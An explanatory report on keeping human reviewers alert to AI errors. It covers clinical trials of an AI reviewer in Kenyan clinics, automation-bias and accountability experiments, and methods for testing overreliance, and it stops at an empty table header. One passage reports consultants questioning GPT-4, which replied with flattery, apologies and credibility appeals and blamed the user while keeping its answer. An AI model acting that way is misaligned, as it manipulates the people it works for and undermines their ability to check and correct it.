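Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has built an AI reviewer called AI Consult into its medical records. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. When an officer finishes part of a record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, GPT-4o checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow displays a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but can do so without changing the record. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, and that the child would otherwise "have just gone home".

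At first, Penda ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. Penda also had to adjust the alert threshold, which is set by instructions and examples in the AI's prompt. Early versions gave so many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed that rule, but it kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

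*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Penda had assigned the tool at random to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer in every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer in every 14). Their median visit took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for the other clinicians. Eight days later, 3.8% of their patients said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

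*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether AI Consult affected patients' health. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed over 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

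The officers with AI Consult wrote better records, and doctors who read the records were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, and the doctors couldn't see what an officer had failed to ask or record.

An experiment at two Nigerian clinics shows that the measured benefit of AI feedback can depend heavily on who judges the work. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor then examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic doctors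 also rated both versions from the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and in about 16 percentage points fewer of the revised ones. The doctors who had examined these 59 patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The academic doctors gave more credit for extra treatment of high blood pressure than the doctors on site did. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have known more about what would help those patients. Either way, the Nigerian results are a reason to treat the 13% and 16% reductions in Kenya as improvements in the record and probably, but not certainly, in the care.

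The Nigerian system had no real threshold for making recommendations, and it averaged 3.8 per patient. According to GPT-5's classification, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away, though a doctor's plan isn't always the right one. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they hardly filtered the advice. Yet they said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and reported an AI error in only 0.5%.

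### Checking peer reviews and code

Outside medicine, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised test at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. An hour after a peer reviewer submitted a review of a paper, an AI system checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. One of the system's models removed trivial comments, and automated tests blocked poor-quality feedback. Of the 22,467 reviews chosen for checking, 18,946 received feedback, usually three or four comments each. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

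Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. They adopted 17.7% of all the AI's comments. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the updated one in 89 pairs. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked pairs in which the reviewer had adopted most of the comments. Papers whose reviews the AI had checked were accepted slightly more often (32.3% compared with 30.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

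The system had a much higher threshold for telling reviewers that they had misread the paper than for other comments. It had to be certain and quote the passage, so it rarely raised such points and mostly asked for more detail. The experiment therefore shows that people will improve the wording of finished work when an AI prompts them to, but it provides little evidence on whether they correct errors of fact. Nobody judged the rejected comments, so it is also unknown whether the 82% that reviewers ignored were worth adopting.

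Programmers seem to act on AI comments more often, at least in one company. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers there marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, and most noticed a minor improvement in the code. But developers can mark a comment as resolved without agreeing with it, so this isn't an acceptance rate. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test by checking whether the code changed in response. Across more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools in 178 software projects, the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code or had been requested by a developer. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which collected 54,713 comments by three newer AI agents, still describes developers' responses as underexplored.

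The effect of requests fits the face-matching result that people follow advice more when they have asked for it. But a check that runs only on request will miss a lot of work. Clinicians had to press a button to start an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

### Alert fatigue

People who see too many false or trivial alerts may stop paying attention to all of them. Penda's clinicians complained of this alert fatigue, and at one stage, acknowledging a red alert could set off another before the clinician had finished typing. To check whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. It ran AI Consult invisibly for the control group, so it could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

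At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, but some clinicians got them too late because the system was slow, and others filled in records after the patient had moved on. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. Korom and colleagues also found larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors after the coaching began.

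In the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 72%. (The 92% isn't the share of flags that were correct, since advice can be sensible even if the record contained no serious error.)

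These studies measured how often people ignored alerts, but none varied the number of false alarms, so they can't show how much fatigue contributed. At ICLR, reviewers who received fewer comments adopted a larger share of them, but those reviewers may have been more careful to begin with.

### Careless first drafts and silence as approval

At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from the alerts. The measure is the AI's own rating, so they may also have learned to write records that satisfy it. The data give no sign that clinicians took less care over the first draft because they knew an AI would check it, but the study lasted 11 weeks, during a period of coaching, and can't show whether people become careless after a year.

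The third risk is that people treat the absence of a flag as confirmation that their work is correct. How safe this is varies widely. In the face-matching experiment, people were wrong on only about 2% of the pairs for which no flag appeared. At Penda, independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the AI's last rating of the diagnosis was green, and in 46.2% of those where it was red. For treatment, the rates were 33.6% for green and 68.1% for red. The colour was therefore informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests, where the doctors found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. These rates are rough because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error.

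Neither study measured whether the AI's silence made people more confident or less likely to look again. The face-matching task moved on to the next pair when there was no disagreement, so people had no chance to reconsider. Penda added its green tick so that clinicians could move on sooner instead of waiting to see whether an alert would appear. But the tick also looks like approval. A message such as "check complete" would end the wait without suggesting that the treatment was right.

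## Keeping the person who signs off responsible and watchful

A person who only approves an AI's decision can sign without examining the case, whereas a person whose finished work is reviewed by an AI has at least examined the case first. Organisations often require the signature so that someone is responsible for the result. But most ways of making people responsible do little to make them check, and some only change who gets blamed.

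### Responsibility, accountability, blame and checking

Suppose an AI reports "no clot", a doctor approves the report, and the patient later collapses because of a clot that was visible on the scan. Four things about the doctor are easy to confuse:

| | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | The doctor sees the outcome as their own doing | Ratings by the person who decided |
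| Formal accountability | The doctor must explain and justify the decision | Experimenters impose it through instructions |
| Blame by others | Patients, managers or jurors find the doctor at fault | Ratings or verdicts by observers |
| Checking | The doctor examines the scan before approving | Time spent, pages opened, errors caught |

The definition of accountability comes from *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes it from responsibility for carrying out a task. A hospital can hold a doctor accountable even if the doctor never felt responsible, and a doctor who feels deeply responsible may still check badly after approving 200 correct reports in a row. Only checking can catch the clot, so the other three help the patient only if they lead the doctor to check more.

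### How an AI that decides first can weaken checking

People who share a task often feel less responsible for it and put in less effort, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1989 Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. An approver can similarly treat the AI as a colleague who has already checked the work.

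Monotony can also make people less watchful. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a moving pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman similarly reported that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to notice its only failure if it came late in a half-hour session than if it came early. But both experiments required continuous watching, while someone who approves separate cases can pause between them.

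Errors also become harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A person who signs off on an accurate AI's work is also looking for something rare.

Even a conscientious approver has a reason to stop checking. If a proper check takes three minutes and the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, finding each error takes about five hours. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000 cases, finding each one takes about 50 hours. An organisation that allows its approvers 20 seconds per case has in effect decided against proper checks.

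In *Automation*, an early report for NASA, Skitka measured how an automated aid affects people's checking. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, as a pilot might. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

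Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six unannounced events, compared with about 60% to 65% for students with it (the report's figures differ slightly). Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Yet the aid improved performance overall because it helped on the many events it got right. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. A manager who looked only at these totals would miss the loss of vigilance.

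Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility missed more of the unannounced events and followed more wrong instructions. But they reported this after the task, so some may have been explaining a performance they already suspected was poor. The sessions included about 67 minutes of monitoring, but Skitka does not break the results down by time, so the experiment shows the effect of having an aid, not of growing tired.

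### Whether people still feel responsible

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They saw six actions each time, and an AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

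People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had less influence on the crash and had understood the situation less well. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility were similar in all groups, so responsibility did not simply shift to the developer.

Over the first nine emergencies, people left with a single action were more accurate than those with six, because the remaining action was always correct. People with two or four actions did no better than those with six. The single-action group also felt less responsible than the others, and it owed its higher accuracy to the AI.

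An approval screen with one answer and a "confirm" button is much like the single-action condition. Adding a second button could restore the feeling of responsibility, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their experiment, people rejected all the actions in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Since the AI made no mistakes until the last round, the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible also catch fewer errors.

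### How observers share out responsibility

Observers also hold a person less responsible as the AI does more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults in China to read about a legal recommendation that had gone wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating facts. Each person read one of three versions and rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, from 1 to 7.

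| What the AI did | What the human did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the draft | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Looked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

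About two thirds of the fall in the human's rating came between the first and second versions, even though the reviewer in the second could still reject the draft. The AI's job, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The participants were also judging a story, so their ratings don't measure whether a real reviewer would have checked less.

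Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,801 people stories about a two-member bank team that had made a lending error. One member was always human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI. On a 100-point scale, people assigned the first employee about 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being that employee and could have protected themselves by blaming the AI.

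Perceived autonomy is the best-supported explanation. People thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would, and those who saw a bigger difference assigned more of the responsibility to the employee. Feeling threatened by AI and doubting that it has a mind did not explain the effect.

The two findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner in the same job, whereas Liu and Li compared an AI that does a little of the work with one that does a lot. An employee may therefore be blamed more when working with an AI than with a human colleague, but less as the AI takes over more of the work. People also did not always blame the employee more than the AI. In the first lending experiment, those who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100.

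An organisation risks making the approver fully responsible on paper while the approver feels little responsibility and outsiders can't agree on how much to assign. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

### Whether accountability increases checking

The idea of using accountability to reduce automation bias dates from the 1990s, when Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. According to Kupfer and colleagues, a later flight-simulation experiment by Skitka's group found that people checked the automation more and made better decisions when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

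The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. If so, an employer would gain more from selecting careful people than from telling everyone they are accountable.

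Kupfer and colleagues tested the kind of notice an employer might use. Their 93 participants, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored each applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

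| In the first task | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, of five | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The warning about errors significantly increased the number of pages people opened, but the statement about responsibility did not. In the second task, the warned group also opened about twice as many interview transcripts as the group with basic instructions. Most other measures of checking showed no clear difference. Neither message significantly improved people's choices, perhaps because the task was easy enough for every group to get more than 80% right.

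People told about their responsibility agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those given basic instructions). An employer who relied on a survey would conclude that the notice had worked, but the software's records show no significant increase in checking.

One explanation from Kupfer and colleagues is that people perform better when they have to account for how they decided rather than for the result. That doesn't fit this experiment very well, because participants expected to explain their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, so one more sentence about responsibility adds little. Staff who have worked unobserved for years might respond more, but none of these studies tested that.

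The warned group may have checked more because it had a reason to expect errors. A second experiment in Skitka's report supports this idea. It compared three kinds of instruction on the same flight task, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. People told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those also taught about the mistakes people typically make with automation followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

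Even the training had no effect on how often people missed events that the aid failed to announce. People who have been warned that instructions may be wrong can check each one as it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that training and changes to procedure, the usual responses to overreliance, don't address all of its causes.

Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals either. On average, people missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, which probably explains some of the failure. Still, the result suggests that organisations that add a second approver to the same screen may catch fewer extra errors than they expect. In the hybrid confirmation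 tree, by contrast, the second person judges the case without the AI's influence.

### Prompts when the person and the AI disagree

A reminder might work better if it appears when it matters. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China, who diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 and could revise their own if the two differed. Three of the four groups read a statement about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility, and got a matching prompt during each case. In the "dynamic" version, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

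| Responsibility statement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference to accuracy. Telling them that responsibility was equally shared may have lowered it (*p* = 0.07) and left their confidence much further from their accuracy. The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the group with no statement (95% interval 4 to 21 points).

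The physicians' first diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four groups, so the differences arose when they revised. The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the other two. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change, which is what an organisation wants from an approver.

Each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so diffusion of responsibility is only a guess at why the equal group did poorly. The dynamic group also got its reminders at a different time, so its benefit could come from stopping to think about a disagreement and have little to do with responsibility.

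This design also shows the reminder only when the physician and the AI disagree. The physicians had to record their own diagnosis first, and if the AI agreed, the next case appeared immediately. A doctor who sees only the AI's "no clot" and an approval button would never get the reminder.

### Explanations and answers that argue back

Organisations often give approvers an explanation of the AI's answer so that they can check it. An explanation may also make the AI seem more competent and more like the decision-maker. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was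 right only half the time.

People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. When the analysis accounted for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. An explanation could therefore help people examine an answer while also making them less inclined to do so.

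The random assignment supports only part of this chain. Seeing explanations had a published correlation of 0.10 with assigning responsibility to the AI, and about the same with harmful switches. With 200 people, either could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated transparency, trust and responsibility in one survey after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have justified doing so by calling the AI responsible. The experiment is a reason to test whether explanations have this side effect, but it doesn't prove that they shift responsibility.

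A chatbot can also answer questions about its own work, so questioning it looks like a way to check that work. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh describes the results in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, where Kellogg teaches. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

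When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be thorough, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, the replies combined appeals to GPT-4's credibility, logic and the working relationship. One reply shifted the blame to the consultant: "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

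The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023, which limits how far the result applies to current models. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and if it doesn't, defending a recommendation isn't necessarily a fault. This objection matters less for an approver, who needs to know whether the reply contains new evidence.

GPT-4's tendency to defend its answers also seems to conflict with the diagnostic experiments by Lopez and colleagues, in which GPT-4o nearly always gave up its answer. Their prompts argued for a specific alternative diagnosis, whereas the consultants often asked for clarification or justification. A model may defend its answer when questioned but abandon it when the user proposes another. Neither response shows whether the original answer was right. To check it, the approver has to look outside the conversation, at the scan, the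 accounts or the source document. Walsh reports that the researchers give the same advice and also suggest having separate AI "judge agents" criticise the output. The consultants' experiment tested neither remedy.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

An approver who fears a lawsuit has to consider how a jury would see the decision. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

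In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. 74.7% of people given the first version sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those given the second, a difference of about 22 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 11.

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so only the workflow could have changed the blame. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading the scan before seeing the AI's flag from the effect of reading it twice. Jurors may value an independent judgment, or they may give credit for extra effort. Participants also answered individually after reading a summary, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates.

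A hospital could adopt double reading to protect its radiologists, though more than half of the jurors would still have found against the radiologist in the case they judged. It is less clear that double reading would protect patients, because judging first did not reliably help people catch AI errors. In that case, the AI was right, and the second reading did not help the patient.

Legal blame can also push radiologists towards accepting the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an earlier experiment by the same team in which jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Baird argues that this makes disagreeing too risky for radiologists, and that patients face unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety as a result. The same incentive would favour approving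 an AI's "no clot" when the AI has missed a clot. Telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the blame, presumably because it reminded them that a radiologist can have good reason to disagree with the AI.

### Which measures improve checking

Some of the best evidence supports training staff on the mistakes people make with automation, although this training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Training can also let people experience the system's failures. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control experiments in which people who had met errors during practice later relied less on the system. The researchers suggest repeating warnings regularly and occasionally inserting deliberate errors into the system, then pointing out the ones staff miss. The deliberate errors also mean that the approver encounters errors more often. The evidence comes mostly from short experiments, so nobody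 knows how often staff would need a refresher.

Asking for a second look when the person and the AI disagree is promising, but the evidence comes from one small trial, and the person has to judge the case first. Where judging every case first would take too long, an organisation could require it for a random sample and for the cases where an error would do most harm. An approver with two hours a day can check 40 cases for three minutes each or glance at 360 for 20 seconds each. If the cases are well chosen, the 40 longer checks are more likely to catch a rare error that takes three minutes to find.

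The approver also needs the original evidence, enough time to read it and the power to do something other than confirm. These are necessary because even an approver who feels responsible can't find a clot without seeing the scan. No experiment here tested all of these together.

There is much less support for a signature box, a "Verify" label, a notice that the user is fully responsible, or a second approver who looks at the same AI output. Matschak and colleagues recommend a message that the final decision remains the user's, but the closest tests, in personnel selection and diagnosis, showed no clear benefit from stressing responsibility. A patient can still see from a signature whom to ask for an explanation, and a record of an independent first reading may help a radiologist in court. An organisation that uses these measures to show that a person is overseeing the AI should also be able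 to show how many of the AI's errors that person catches.

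## Testing for blind acceptance before and after introduction

An organisation can only find out how many of an AI's errors people catch by watching them work on cases where it knows the AI is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), compliance tests are likely to range from checklists to experiments. Experiments take more time and expertise, but they can show whether staff override the AI in the right cases, while a checklist can confirm that they have an override button.

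### Comparing roles on the same cases

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, similar to those staff will handle, and record the AI's answer to each.
2. Have staff judge some of the cases without AI.
3. Have them judge others under at least two possible roles, such as an advisor whose answer they see first and a reviewer.
4. Rotate the cases so that each one appears under every arrangement but nobody sees the same case twice.
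5. Report the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

Here are invented results for a yes-or-no question and an AI that is right 90% of the time:

| Arrangement | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 60% | 82.5% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Advisor | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Reviewer | 92% | 55% | 88.3% |

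With the advisor, people accept 60% of the AI's errors. Without advice, they would have made 40% of the same errors themselves (first row), so the advice accounts for the other 20 points. This effect isn't visible in the overall column because the advisor helps when the AI is right, which is far more common.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, one form of assistance made people much more accurate on the 46 hard items that the AI got right, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate on the 76 that the AI got wrong.

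### How many AI errors a test needs

A test with 200 ordinary cases may seem large, but if the AI errs in 10% of them, it contains only 20 errors. Suppose people accept six of those, for an overreliance rate of 30%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.20,

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The same test measures underreliance much better, because it contains 180 right answers. If people reject 10% of them, the margin is about 4 points.

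Narrowing the margin for overreliance to 5 points takes

1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323 AI errors,

or 3,230 ordinary cases, for each role. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one role lowers overreliance from 30% to 20%, an organisation needs about 290 AI errors under each role.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. When each person judges many cases, the judgments are correlated, since someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of AI errors each person judges and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgments. With 20 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the test needs about 940 judgments of AI errors from 47 people.

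Testing many people on a handful of errors doesn't solve the problem, because errors differ too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to check a coding agent's work, some of which contained defects that had passed the automatic checks. People fixed the defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. A test built on either task alone would be badly misleading.

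### Planted errors

Few organisations can spare 3,230 cases, so testers often plant errors, either by inserting wrong AI answers or by choosing past cases that the AI got wrong. If half the answers are wrong, 646 cases contain 323 errors.

The overall score then needs adjusting. In the invented example, if the AI were wrong on half the cases, people would score 67.5% with the advisor and 73.5% with the reviewer, but at the AI's real error rate they do better with the advisor. Testers should therefore calculate the two error rates separately and weight them by how often the AI is right in ordinary work.

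Weighting can't correct for a change in behaviour, and people who keep encountering errors have a reason to look harder. The closest evidence comes from searches for rare targets without AI advice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform classified images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the remaining images throughout the study. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

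*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets also helped people find rare letters on a screen. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, and seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback. If AI errors work the same way, a test full of planted errors will understate overreliance in ordinary work. An organisation can check this by giving one group errors at the normal rate and another errors at the test's higher rate.

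Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. When experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026), they detected 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Planting only glaring errors would have made the experts look more careful than they were. The AI's own past mistakes are usually the best errors to plant.

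After introduction, the change in behaviour becomes an advantage. In threat image projection, airports add pictures of weapons or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and then tell the screener that they were fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require it, and warns that unrealistic images could make it less effective. An organisation that plants AI errors in live work must correct them before any decision takes effect.

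The extra vigilance may not last. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted error may do little to keep people alert for the rest of the week.

### Long test sessions

A longer test may itself increase overreliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people identify occupations from 50 short biographies. The AI made exactly one error in each block of five biographies. In most conditions, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block, or about 13 points from the first to the last. Among people who did all 50 in one session, the time per biography fell from roughly 25 seconds to 11.

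That looks like boredom, but people may also have come to trust an AI that was usually right, as they might at work. The researchers tried to tell these explanations apart by giving some participants the biographies in sets of five, at least an hour apart. This brought no clear improvement, perhaps because participants found ten sessions annoying. Until someone settles the question, a test should use sessions about as long as a normal stretch of work, shuffle the cases and compare early answers with late ones.

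### Finding the cause of a poor result

A high overreliance rate can mean either that people follow the AI too often or that they follow it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these faults by comparing four scores. The table shows these scores for the 100 cases used earlier to compare advice with the hybrid confirmation tree.

| Score | How to calculate it | Correct out of 100 |
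|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the person or always follow the AI, whichever is better | 77 |
| Benchmark | An ideal decision-maker picks the better answer in each case | 90 |
| Limited benchmark | The same decision-maker may follow the AI in only as many disagreements as real people did | 78.7 |
| Actual score | People with AI advice | 73.5 |

The difference between benchmark and baseline, 13 points, is the most that combining the two can add. The framework expresses each loss as a share of it:

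Reliance loss = (90 − 78.7) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.87

Discrimination loss = (78.7 − 73.5) ÷ 13 = 0.40

The two add up to more than 1 because people scored below the baseline. People followed the AI in 29% of disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 62%. By this standard, they followed the AI too rarely, even though they ended up accepting 55% of its wrong answers.

A large reliance loss isn't necessarily easy to fix. People who followed the AI more often but were no better at telling when it was right would still reach only about 77.5. The benchmark of 90 is an upper limit because it assumes the available information always reveals who is right. The framework offers a more cautious estimate, made by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

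Gagan Bansal and colleagues had suggested that AI explanations failed to help people answer law school admission questions because the explanations encouraged overreliance. A reanalysis with the framework found a different main cause. People did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

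In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even the ideal decision-maker hardly beat the AI alone. An organisation should therefore calculate the gap between baseline and benchmark before it compares roles. If the gap is tiny, no role can add much accuracy.

### What to log after introduction

Once the AI is in use, the software can record what people do with its answers. Each record needs careful interpretation.

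| What to log | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
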